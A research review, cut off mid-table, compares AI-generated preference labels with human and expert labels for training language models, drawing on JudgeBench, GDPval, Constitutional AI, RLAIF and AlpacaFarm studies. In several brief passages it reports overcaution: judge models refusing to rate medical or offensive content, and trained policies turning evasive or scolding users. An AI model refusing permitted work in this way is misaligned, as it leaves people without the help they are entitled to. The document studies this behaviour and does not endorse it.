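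The gap between AI and human priorities depends on the data and on what people were asked. In the PKU data, people's judgments of safety alone reversed 32.1% of the ordering implied by their overall preferences, and their judgments of helpfulness reversed 25.6%. The three models differed from the overall human ranking by 16 to 25%, so changing the question altered human priorities at least as much as replacing people with one of these models. The rankings are also imprecise, with standard errors of about three to seven percentage points for the large models, and they depend on how GPT-4o interpreted each principle.

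Lee and colleagues warn that AI labels can pass a model's biases to the policy trained with them, which may amplify those biases. They recommend treating trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment, where such errors could do serious harm.

### Which biases remain in newer models?

Capable models still preferred their own answers in 2025, though long reasoning reduced the harmful form of this bias. Many current models reason before answering, which may help, but a developer who turns reasoning off to save money could lose that benefit.

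It is less clear how much position bias remains in newer models. He and colleagues' 2025 study used labelers released in 2024 or earlier, and we can't infer how a 2026 model would behave from a large swing in Llama 3.1 70B. Developers can check their own labeler cheaply by reversing the order of the responses in a few hundred pairs.

Shared preferences are harder to test for. Judges from different companies agreed closely in Huang and colleagues' 2026 study, but this could be due to shared biases as well as sound judgment. Omar and colleagues' test does not show whether length, style or something else made GPT-5.6 Terra's labels on chat responses match people's less well.

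## How do AI labels compare with expert judgments and checkable answers?

AI labelers agree with professionals less often than with crowd workers. In dietetics, mental health and a wide range of office work, they agreed with experts 5 to 12 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. On questions with known answers, a labeler's accuracy depends largely on whether it could have answered the question itself. Models that reason before judging do much better on these questions.

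Expert judgments and checkable answers are stricter tests of AI labels than agreement with crowd workers. Crowd workers' choices are a reasonable guide to which of two birthday poems people will enjoy, but a weak one when a response contains an error that only a specialist would notice. In one study, a dietitian rejected a response about diabetes because it failed to convey the dangers of the ketogenic diet. Most crowd workers wouldn't know to look for that warning, and an AI labeler that also missed it would agree with them.

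*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a judge comparing two responses should consider first whether each follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. The paper argues that when a problem is too hard to check in the time available, people reverse this order and choose the response that is longer or sounds more plausible.

### Dietitians, psychologists and other professionals

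For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, who averaged about 10 and 15 years of experience, respectively. For each of 25 questions in their own field, the experts chose between a response from GPT-4o and one from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs. OpenAI ran a larger comparison for GDPval, a test of models on realistic work tasks from 44 occupations.

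| Field | Experts | Experts with each other | AI with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics | 10 dietitians | 75% | 64%, or 68% when told to act as an expert |
| Mental health | 10 psychologists | 72% | 60%, or 64% when told to act as an expert |
| GDPval, 44 occupations | Usually three graders per piece of work | 70.8% | 65.7% |

The first two rows are based on very little data. Szymanski and colleagues report only multiples of 4% for GPT-4's overall preferences, which suggests that they compared GPT-4 with one combined expert verdict on each of the 25 questions. If so, GPT-4 matched the dietitians on 16 questions and the psychologists on 15, and each rate has a margin of error of about 19 points. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert added one match in each field.

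A combined verdict would also make the experts' 75% and 72% too low as baselines, because matching a majority is easier than matching one colleague. In a simple model where each pair has one right answer, experts who agree with each other that often would match the majority verdict of a large group of colleagues on about 83 to 85% of pairs. GPT-4's real shortfall could therefore be closer to 20 points than to 12.

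Szymanski and colleagues then gave the same questions to ten lay users per field. GPT-4 agreed with lay users on 80% of questions in each field, or 40 of 50 in total, compared with 31 of 50 for experts. Chance alone would only occasionally produce a difference this large. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 learned lay preferences because developers mostly collect preference labels from people without professional training. As this theory predicts, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert lowered its agreement with lay users by four points and raised its agreement with experts by the same amount, but four points is only one question in each field.

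In their written explanations, experts objected to outdated dietary advice, treatments without good evidence, and diagnoses based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and repeated details from the responses instead. It also tended to treat a more detailed response as a clearer one. A psychologist praised one response for being short, because too much information could worry a reader who might have obsessive-compulsive disorder. However, GPT-4 wrote its explanations after it had chosen, so they may not show how it chose.

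*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used much longer tasks, which took a professional seven hours on average. Experts from the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. For 220 of the tasks, the researchers also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to imitate the experts' comparisons.

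The two GDPval agreement rates are more comparable than most because both measure agreement with individual experts, on largely the same work. A win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and two graders' agreement on a comparison is one minus the difference between their scores. A grader who prefers the model's work therefore half agrees with one who calls a tie. If we ignore ties and assume one right answer per comparison, the experts would be right about 82% of the time and the automated grader about 74%, an eight-point gap in accuracy compared with a five-point gap in agreement.

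A grader with no ability to judge the work could still agree with the experts fairly often here. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, won or tied only 47.6% of its comparisons, so a grader that always chose the human's work without opening the files would have agreed with the experts at least 52% of the time on that model and more often on weaker ones. This may partly explain why agreement was highest on the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues give another reason, which is that weaker models' work is easier to tell from a professional's.

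The grader agreed with experts less when it assessed strong OpenAI models, which the researchers link to self-preference. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't browse the internet, run languages other than Python, or handle some audio and fonts. They made the grader public but don't consider it a full substitute for experts. Unlike this grader, an off-the-shelf AI labeler hasn't been trained in how professionals grade, so it might do worse.

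Another comparison, from law, involves grading rather than choosing between two responses. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and another model graded their answers. Its grades diverged substantially from those of the examining committee, which consisted of judges and experienced members of the chamber.

### Pairs with a known right answer

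Experts can disagree or be wrong, so some researchers use questions whose answers a program can check. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from existing tests of this kind. It includes knowledge questions from college-level exams, math questions from competitions, coding questions from programming contests, and logic puzzles and other reasoning problems.

They made each pair as follows:

1. Have GPT-4o answer the same question several times.
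2. Check each answer automatically, and have a second model confirm that an answer marked wrong isn't merely in the wrong format.
3. Discard questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong.
4. Pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.

Because one model wrote both answers, differences in style give a judge little help. The method also selects questions on which GPT-4o was unreliable, so the model's wrong answers tend to contain subtle mistakes. It produced 350 pairs, of which 154 tested knowledge and only 42 tested coding.

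Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. It got credit if it chose the correct answer both times, or chose it once and called a tie the other time. For all the scores below, judges received the same prompt, with instructions to write their own answer before comparing the two.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 35% | 35% | 34% | 21% | 33% |
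| GPT-4o | 51% | 54% | 75% | 60% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 66% | 66% | 64% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 83% | 80% | 93% | 73% |
| o1-preview | 66% | 80% | 86% | 86% | 75% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 68% | 90% | 88% | 100% | 81% |

With a simpler prompt that asked only for a choice, GPT-4o scored 51%. Tan and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, which is too harsh given their scoring rule. A judge that tossed a new coin each time would choose the correct answer in both orders on only 25% of pairs, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. A guessing judge would score 50% if it always kept the same guess in both orders. GPT-4o was reliably right on about half the pairs and either wrong or inconsistent on the rest, and those two failures affect training labels differently.

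The same rule makes it harder to compare judges with reward models, which scored 59 to 64%. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B reached 62%, while Llama 3.1 8B itself reached only 41% as a judge. Changing the order of the answers can't change a reward model's choice, so its chance score is 50%. That advantage may explain some of the 21-point gap.

Reasoning made a large difference. The last three judges in the table reason at length before they answer. For o3-mini, the overall score rose from 71% at low effort to 77% at medium and 81% at high. From GPT-4o to o3-mini at high effort, the coding score rose by 40 points but the knowledge score by only 17. More reasoning can help a model find a bug in code, but it can't supply a fact about chemistry or law that the model never learned.

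### Could the labeler have answered the question?

Tan and colleagues tested whether judging is easier than solving by having the same models solve the JudgeBench questions directly. Judging seems like it should be easier, since the judge already has a correct answer in front of it.

| Model | All questions: solved / judged correctly | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% / 57% | 59% / 75% | 74% / 60% |
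| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% / 64% | 61% / 66% | 88% / 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% / 47% | 38% / 64% | 64% / 26% |

Overall, the models were about as good at judging answers as at solving the problems. Judging was easier than solving in math, where logical slips may stand out in written-out steps. It was harder in coding, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write working programs for many problems on which it couldn't reliably tell a working program from a broken one. The scoring rule could explain part of the coding gap, because a judge had to be right with the two programs shown in both orders, while a solver needed only one correct attempt.

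Using human labels as the standard, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, also found that models were better at grading responses to questions they could answer themselves. The study combined existing datasets with BFF-Bench, a new set of difficult questions, many about accounting and finance. A judge could have high overall agreement with people and still do badly on the questions it couldn't answer.

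Suppose a labeler can answer 80% of the questions in a dataset and agrees with experts on 90% of those, but on only 55% of the rest. Its overall agreement of 83% looks good, but its labels are nearly worthless on the hardest fifth of the questions, where the policy most needs correction.

The researchers address this by giving the judge a correct reference answer written by a person. With better references, a weaker judge such as Qwen2.5 7B could outperform a stronger one. This fits the results of Han and colleagues, who gave all their judges reference answers and found that even Llama 3 8B came fairly close to the experts. The same reference can be used for every pair of responses to a prompt, so an expert doesn't have to read each pair.

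A reference answer helps an AI labeler much less when the labeler writes it itself. In JudgeBench, prompting GPT-4o to do this raised its score only from 51% to 57%. If the labeler's own answer is wrong, comparing responses with it can make the label worse, because a response with the same mistake will look correct.

References work only where people can establish the right answer, which isn't always easy, even in finance. In the labels Krumdick and colleagues published, annotators could mark a response as correct, incorrect or "not sure". A GPT-4o answer about the risk of a two-stock portfolio received one "incorrect" and two "not sure" labels. For such a question, a written reference from someone who has worked through the calculation is a better standard than the annotators' vote.

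### Agreement varies widely between tasks

The studies so far each cover a few fields. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-labeled items. JUDGE-BENCH is unrelated to JudgeBench. Most of its items are ratings of a single text, but two of the datasets consist of pairs of responses in which one follows the user's instructions better.

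The table gives some of GPT-4o's kappas. The last column is the average kappa between one person's ratings and the combined ratings of everyone who judged the same item, where the researchers could calculate it.

| What the judge assessed | GPT-4o with people | One person with the group |
|---|---|---|
| Which response follows the instructions (ordinary pairs) | 0.84 | |
| Whether a summary is factually consistent | 0.72 | 0.74 |
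| Which response follows the instructions (pairs designed to mislead) | 0.58 | |
| Toxicity in conversations with a chatbot | 0.49 | |
| Type of reasoning used to solve a problem | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Qualities of replies in casual conversation | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Medical safety | 0.01 | |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o's average kappa on tasks with fixed categories was 0.28. The human figures are slightly inflated because each person's own rating is part of the group result, but that can't explain a gap as large as the one between 0.05 and 0.58.

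The two rows on following instructions are the most relevant to preference labels. With two options in balanced order, kappas of 0.84 and 0.58 correspond to about 92% and 79% agreement. Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller open model, dropped from 0.54 on ordinary pairs to 0.06, close to chance, on misleading ones. Testing it only on ordinary pairs would not have revealed this weakness.

Refusals explain some of the poor results on safety. Models sometimes declined to judge medical or offensive content, or gave an explanation without a verdict, and the researchers replaced these responses with randomly drawn labels. Random labels pull kappa toward zero, so they could have produced the 0.01 for medical safety but not the −0.24, which means GPT-4o tended to disagree with people about which conversations were safe. People also often disagreed with each other on that task.

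Bavaresco and colleagues found that on tasks with graded ratings, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Szymanski and colleagues found the same pattern, and their study is the cleaner test, though small, because they asked both groups the same questions. In Bavaresco and colleagues' study, experts and non-experts rated different datasets, so the expert tasks may have been harder for models. Bavaresco and colleagues also told the models to answer without explaining, and when they tried adding a reasoning step, it did not consistently improve the results. They tested models released before o1-preview and o3-mini, so the result provides little evidence about judges trained to reason at length.

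### Have stronger models changed this by 2026?

GPT-4's parity with crowd workers carries over best to pairs the labeler can check itself, such as math problems, code, and instructions with clear requirements. A reasoning model is probably better than a typical crowd worker at choosing between two solutions to a competition problem, although JudgeBench's model scores don't show how crowd workers would do. Parity also extends reasonably well to factual questions when the labeler has a trustworthy reference answer.

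It doesn't carry over to professional advice. The shortfall was 11 to 12 points for GPT-4 in 2024 and 5 points for the GPT-5 grader in 2025. This is weak evidence of progress because the tasks were very different and OpenAI had trained its grader for its task.

A small test suggests that newer models can still overrate accuracy. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters scored a chatbot's answers to students' policy questions from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.67 and people 1.63 on whether the chatbot's sources supported its answer, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.44 and people 1.24 on whether the answer was correct, with a kappa of only 0.14. GPT-5.4 could check answers against the passages the chatbot had retrieved, but it may have had no way to tell when the chatbot had retrieved the wrong policy. If that was the cause, a stronger judge wouldn't help unless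 it also had the right document.

Results on JudgeBench have probably improved since o3-mini's 81%. Models that are better at solving problems are also better at judging answers, and models have become much better at math and code since o3-mini came out in early 2025. But *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) still uses the benchmark's original pairs, whose mistakes come from 2024 models. A high score on those pairs would not show that a 2026 labeler can find the mistakes of a 2026 policy.

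Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. As a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% on the pairs built from GPT-4o's answers but 45% on those built from its own. Some of the drop is inevitable because the method selects questions that the answering model finds difficult. However, GPT-4o also scored slightly lower on Claude's pairs than on its own, so the better model's mistakes seem to be harder to detect in general. A developer faces the same difficulty when a frontier model, however strong, labels responses from its successor.

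*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human labels may stop being a reliable standard in specialized fields where models surpass people. Low agreement with experts could then mean that the AI labels were right and the experts were wrong, and researchers would need independently verifiable answers to find out.

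## Do models trained on AI labels turn out as well?

On summaries, policies trained on AI labels perform about as well as those trained on human labels. Results for conversations and open-ended instructions conflict. One study found a tie, and two others found that human labels did better by five to seven percentage points. In most of these experiments a strong model labeled responses for a much weaker one, so they are weaker evidence about training a model as capable as its labeler.

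### Constitutional AI, 2022

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used AI labels to teach an assistant which responses were harmful and human labels to teach it which were helpful. In the first of two stages, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, criticized its own answers, and rewrote them. For example, when a user wanted to hack into a neighbor's wifi, the model named an app, criticized that answer because hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy, and rewrote it to advise against hacking. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

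In the second stage, this fine-tuned model generated two responses to each prompt, and a separate language model chose the less harmful one. For each pair, the researchers gave the second model one of 16 principles, picked at random. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers combined the resulting 182,831 AI labels with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both.

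Crowd workers then chatted with pairs of models and chose the better reply at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, across 24 saved versions of the models. The models trained with AI labels were significantly more harmless than the model trained entirely on human labels, without a large loss of helpfulness.

However, the two kinds of policy differed in more than their labels. Reinforcement learning with AI labels started from the model already trained on the rewritten answers, while reinforcement learning with human labels started from a plain pretrained model. The human labels also came from an earlier project with different workers and different pairs of responses.

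The instructions had also changed. The workers who supplied the original labels judged only harm, so a canned reply such as "I can't answer that" often won. For the new test, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer a reply that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. This penalized the policy trained on human labels, which had learned to be evasive, and its harmlessness score fell late in training. The same policy kept improving on a separate measure, which estimated how harmful people would find each response on a scale from 0 to 4. It therefore seems to have lost comparisons for being evasive rather than harmful.

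The experiment showed that a short list of principles could replace tens of thousands of human judgments about harm. It doesn't show whether human labels collected under the new instructions would have worked as well. The AI labels were easier to revise, because the researchers could change their criteria by rewriting a principle instead of collecting new human labels. But with too much training on the AI labels, the policy scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts.

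### The same pairs with two sets of labels

Lee and colleagues removed most of these differences. For summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, they took existing datasets in which people had labeled every pair, and had PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on each set of labels and one policy with each reward model. All the reward models and policies started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest model in the family. The summary dataset contained about 92,000 pairs, and the other two had more than 40,000 training pairs each.

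Evaluators compared the finished policies on about 2,000 items in total, with three people judging each item. For summaries and helpfulness, they ranked the responses from best to worst, with no ties. For harmlessness, they rated each response separately as harmful or harmless, because many were equally safe.

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate against the SFT model | 71% | 73% |
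| Corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Summaries, head to head | 50% | 50% |
| Corrected for length | 47% | 53% |
| Helpfulness, win rate against the SFT model | 63% | 64% |
| Corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Helpfulness, head to head | 52% | 48% |
| Corrected for length | 50% | 50% |
| Harmless responses (SFT model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Corrected for length | 91% | 78% |

The policies trained on human labels and on AI labels often wrote similar summaries. In one Reddit post, the writer had bought a computer for 5,000 kroner and a monitor for about 2,000, and his mother wanted him to return the computer. The SFT model's summary left out the prices. The policy trained on human labels gave both prices correctly. The policy trained on AI labels said the computer cost 7,000 kroner, but added that some of the money came from a shared family card. Lee and colleagues noticed that the policy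 trained on human labels sometimes invented details and the one trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. When evaluators scored 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the differences were not statistically significant.

The 2,000 items covered all the experiments in the study, so each comparison used only some of them. The researchers report a p-value of 0.07 for a three-point gap between two win rates. That would be consistent with about 1,500 ratings per policy, or 500 items with three raters each. If so, each win rate has a margin of error of roughly three to four points. The head-to-head results therefore make a large advantage for either kind of label unlikely, but they don't rule out a two- or three-point advantage.

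The 12-point lead on harmlessness is too large to be due to chance. But the harmless rate doesn't measure usefulness, and a policy that answered every question with "I don't know" would score 100%. The AI labeler may have identified harm more accurately than the human annotators, or its labels may have made the policy more cautious.

The researchers also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but after they corrected for length, neither AI nor human labels produced a meaningful improvement over the SFT model. The three published tasks are therefore ones where preference training worked.

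### How much of the improvement was length?

Both kinds of label taught the policies to write longer summaries, which evaluators often prefer. To estimate what would happen at equal length, Lee and colleagues fitted a curve to the evaluators' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a + b × length of A / length of B)

Here a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. Setting the length ratio to 1 gives the corrected win rate, σ(a + b).

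On summaries, correcting for length removed more than half of the advantage over the SFT model. The win rate fell from 71% to 59% with AI labels and from 73% to 61% with human labels. Some of what the correction removed may have been real quality, since a longer summary can include more of the post. But both win rates fell by 12 points, so length doesn't explain why AI and human labels tied.

The correction method could produce the 47% head-to-head result, a small apparent win for human labels, even if the two policies were equally good. Suppose each policy writes 200 characters on half the posts and 100 on the other half, one writing the long summary whenever the other writes the short one, and evaluators choose the longer summary 60% of the time. The length ratio is then 2 on half the posts and 0.5 on the rest. The fitted curve gives the first policy a corrected win rate of 47%, and would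 give the second policy the same rate if the researchers swapped their names, because 2 is further from 1 than 0.5 is. Real summaries probably vary less in length, so this distortion may explain only part of the three-point gap from 50%.

### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

Before training the policies, Lee and colleagues tested how often each reward model gave the higher score to the response people had preferred, using pairs the model had not seen. Reward models trained on human labels were more accurate than those trained on AI labels for summarization (79.3% versus 74.2%), helpfulness (76.0% versus 67.8%) and harmlessness (72.1% versus 69.7%). Yet the policies trained with human and AI labels tied on summarization and helpfulness, and the policy trained with AI labels did better on harmlessness.

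Part of the explanation is that this test favors human labels. The same annotators labeled the training pairs and the test pairs, so a reward model can score well by learning their particular habits. New evaluators, who may not have shared those habits, judged the finished policies. In OpenAI's test with five groups of annotators, reward models were about three points more accurate on the groups they had learned from than on a group they had not. An effect of that size could explain more than half of the gap on summaries, but less than half of the gap on helpfulness.

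Another difference is that the AI labels were graded, while the human labels only recorded which response was preferred. Bai and colleagues found that graded labels from their AI labeler worked much better than plain ones. A reward model trained on graded labels might give more useful scores even if it picks the preferred response less often, because reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the scores are as well as which is higher.

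Another possible explanation is that the summary task was easy to improve on, so even poor labels were good enough. Lee and colleagues trained one more policy with labels from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. In a separate test, they also compared two prompts for PaLM 2 Large.

| Source of summary labels | Reward model accuracy | Win rate against the SFT model | Corrected for length |
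|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| PaLM 2 Large | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| Separate test: PaLM 2 Large, short prompt | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| Separate test: PaLM 2 Large, long prompt with reasoning | 74.2% | 67% | 63% |

The reward model trained on the smallest labeler's labels was wrong on a third of the test pairs, but the resulting policy did almost as well as the others. After the length correction, that policy equaled the one trained on the large model's labels. If such different labels lead to nearly the same win rate, a tie between policies trained on human and AI labels is weaker evidence that the labels are equally good.

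The evaluation could still detect some differences. In the separate test, evaluators preferred the policy trained with the longer prompt 59% of the time, although that prompt raised the labeler's agreement with people by only two points and produced a less accurate reward model. This comparison covered only one pair of policies, and the researchers say general conclusions would require more experiments. Win rates also varied when the labeler and prompt stayed the same, from 71% in the main experiment to 67% in the separate test, a bigger difference than the one between human and AI labels.

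The researchers also used a language model to help choose the final version of each policy. They picked four versions with high reward scores, used the model to compare each version's responses with the SFT model's, and read about a dozen examples themselves. The policies trained on human labels therefore received a little AI feedback too, which may have brought the results slightly closer together.

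### AlpacaFarm, where human labels did better

The comparison in AlpacaFarm is less well known and less favorable to AI labels. Human judges gave the policy trained on crowd workers' labels a 55% win rate against Davinci003, the policy trained on GPT-4's labels 50%, and the SFT model 44%. Training on GPT-4's labels thus produced a little more than half as much improvement over the SFT model as training on human labels.

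Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on 10,000 example answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote two responses to each of another 10,000 instructions, and either the workers or GPT-4 chose between them. Judges compared the finished models with Davinci003 on 805 new instructions. Because that sample is small, the size of the five-point gap is uncertain.

| | Lee and colleagues, summaries | Dubois and colleagues |
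|---|---|---|
| AI labeler | PaLM 2 Large | GPT-4, with a single prompt |
| Policy | PaLM 2 Extra-Small | LLaMA 7B |
| Pairs | About 92,000 in the full dataset | 10,000 |
| People who labeled the pairs | OpenAI's annotators in 2020 | Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| People who judged the policies | New evaluators | Apparently the same group of workers |
| Form of the AI labels | Graded, averaged over both orders | Plain choices, in shuffled order |
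| Opponent | The SFT model, and each other | Davinci003 |

The most important difference is probably who judged the results. In AlpacaFarm, the same small group of workers apparently both labeled the training pairs and judged the policies, so a policy trained on their labels could learn their particular tastes. In Lee and colleagues' study, the people who provided the human labels took no part in the evaluation, so neither policy had this advantage.

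The advantage is fair if the workers represent the model's future users, because developers collect labels to learn those users' tastes. In that case, AlpacaFarm's result is the more relevant one. But the study used at most 16 workers, selected for agreeing with a few researchers. A third group of judges could have shown whether the policy trained on human labels appealed to people in general.

The training settings may also have favored human labels. Dubois and colleagues report that the best settings differ between human and simulated feedback. For the GPT-4 policy, they chose the version saved after 30 training steps to match the best policy trained on their noisy simulated labels. People might have liked a later version more or less than this one.

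The training method affected the results at least as much as the labels did. All of the following win rates come from the same human labels and the same kind of human judging:

| Training method | Win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 55% |
| Writing 1,024 responses and keeping the one the reward model scores highest | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring responses | 46% |
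| Fine-tuning on the responses people chose, with no reward model | 38% |

Training on human labels with the third method produced a worse model than training on GPT-4's labels with the first. Only the first method was tested with GPT-4's labels, so it is unclear whether the five-point gap would hold for the others.

### A later comparison with GPT-4o

Researchers still rely on the 2023 experiments. In 2026, Liu and colleagues cited Lee and colleagues for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. *RLTHF* (2025), a more recent test than the 2023 experiments, used GPT-4o to label two of the same datasets, Anthropic's conversations and OpenAI's summaries. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train policies on the AI labels and on the original human labels.

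| Labels | Win rate, Anthropic's conversations | Win rate, OpenAI's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | | 56.4% |

The one-point gap on summaries fits the tie that Lee and colleagues found. The 6.5-point gap on conversations is closer to AlpacaFarm's result than to the tie Lee and colleagues found on helpfulness, even though they also used Anthropic's data. If a model judged these responses, its preferences were probably closer to GPT-4o's than to those of Anthropic's crowd workers, so judge bias would be unlikely to explain the lead for human labels.

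The difference between the two tasks makes sense. A good summary must cover the main points of its source accurately and briefly, which leaves fairly little room for taste, while a conversation allows many kinds of good reply. However, the studies also used different labelers and training methods, which may explain part of the difference.

### Did the labeler make up for weak examples?

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, raised a different objection, that preference labels from GPT-4 might improve a model no more than example answers written by GPT-4 would. Open-source developers often fine-tuned their models on answers from the weaker GPT-3.5 before training them on GPT-4's labels, so the resulting improvement may not show the value of AI labels.

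To test this, the researchers took one set of prompts and several base models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek. They trained each base model in three main ways:

1. Fine-tune it on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
2. Fine-tune it on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then train it on GPT-4's preference labels for the other 90%.
3. Fine-tune it on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, with no preference labels.

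The 10% share was enough for the second method because adding more example answers had brought little further improvement. Each preference pair contained one response from GPT-3.5 and one from the model in training. This worked better than taking both from the model, so it gave AI labels favorable conditions. GPT-4 then compared each finished model's responses with Davinci003's on 805 instructions.

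The second method usually beat the first, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points, as earlier developers had found. But the third method matched or beat the second for every base model. When Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4's answers for both the initial 10% and the preference pairs, training on GPT-4's labels added little or nothing to fine-tuning alone. The pattern was the same when they replaced GPT-4 with Claude.

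They explain this with a simulation in which a policy chooses among 100 possible responses of known quality. A strong teacher's typical response ranks around the 80th percentile, and a weak student's around the 40th. Preference training improves the student, but leaves it below a model that copies the teacher. The reason lies in how such training changes a policy:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

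The simulation sets β, which controls how far the policy may move from its starting point, to 0.1. If one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, training multiplies its odds against the other by e², or about 7. A policy that wrote the better response once for every 10,000 times it wrote the worse one would, after training, still write it about once for every 1,350. Training on labels can therefore make a policy choose its better responses more often, but can't easily make it produce responses it almost never writes.

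The base model also mattered a lot. GPT-4's labels barely helped Llama 7B, so the researchers trained it on pairs that included Mistral 7B's responses instead of its own, but its win rate rose only from 45.0% to 47.6%. Mistral 7B reached 71.1% with its own responses and 68.5% with Llama's. Changing the base model moved the win rate by more than 20 points, compared with less than three for changing the source of the responses. AlpacaFarm's policy was also a LLaMA 7B model, which might help explain its modest improvement with GPT-4's labels. But it gained nearly twice as much from human labels, so a weak base model can't be the full explanation.

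The choice of judge weakens the objection. Sharma and colleagues expected that using one model as both labeler and judge would favor preference training, because the policy learns to produce answers the judge rates highly. But models also tend to give higher ratings to text that resembles their own, and the third method trains a model to write like GPT-4 before GPT-4 judges it. The experiment with Claude has the same problem, since Claude wrote the answers and judged the results. Human judges, or Claude judging models trained on GPT-4's answers, would have provided a cleaner test.

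The study also didn't include human preference labels, so it doesn't directly test whether they are better than AI labels. Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to RLHF. People often write short or careless example answers but can still recognize better ones, so their preferences may add something their examples lack. A strong language model, by contrast, can usually write the better answer itself.

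### When the labeler is no stronger than the policy

The objection does affect how widely the ties in Lee and colleagues' study apply. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes such results to the consistency of AI labels and to a stronger model passing on its knowledge of quality. Consistency alone can't be enough, because GPT-4's labels in AlpacaFarm were far more consistent than the human workers' and still produced a weaker policy. If the results depend on the labeler being stronger than the policy, AI labels should lose most of their value when the two are equally capable.

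The test with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as both labeler and policy counts against this. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time, only three points less often than with the much larger labeler. A labeler therefore doesn't have to be larger than the policy, but it may still have to be better than the example answers used for SFT, which were poor here. Those answers were summaries from the Reddit dataset, and about 80% of the time evaluators preferred summaries from the policies trained on human or AI labels. A small model could have recognized the faults in the Reddit summaries without being able to judge excellent ones.

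A further experiment on helpfulness avoids this difficulty. Instead of using preference labels and a reward model, Lee and colleagues had the labeler score each response from 1 to 10 during training. The reward was the average of the ten scores, weighted by the probability the labeler gave to each. The labeler was an exact copy of the policy before training, and evaluators preferred the trained policy to that copy 66% of the time. Fine-tuning a model on its own ordinary answers should teach it very little, so imitation of a better writer can't explain this improvement. However, preference labels from the same model might work less well than scores. When a small model judged summaries, evaluators preferred the policy trained on its direct scores to the one trained on its preference labels 60% of the time.

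Constitutional AI didn't depend on a stronger labeler either. Its harmlessness labels came from pretrained models in the same series as the policy, or from the helpful model when the labeler had to write out its reasoning. Recognizing a harmful answer may be easier than writing a good refusal, especially when the labeler has a written principle to apply.

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that AlpacaFarm assumes a labeler much more powerful than the policy, and that developers of the most advanced models won't have such a labeler. The same-size test is more relevant to those developers than the headline tie. In that test, AI labels did somewhat worse than human labels had, both before and after the correction for length.

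## Do mixed human and AI labels beat either alone?

Mixing human and AI labels can produce better reward models than using either alone, but simply pooling the two has brought no clear benefit. In the successful mixtures, researchers sent selected pairs to people or used human labels to guide the AI labeler. There is much less evidence that these mixtures also produce better policies.

### Pooling the labels

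Lee and colleagues tried the simplest mixture on summaries. They trained one reward model on both OpenAI's human labels and labels from PaLM 2 Large, used it to train a policy, and compared that policy with one trained on human labels alone.

| | Human and AI labels | Human labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the SFT model | 71% | 74% |
| Corrected for length | 61% | 67% |
| Head to head | 48% | 52% |
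| Corrected for length | 46% | 54% |

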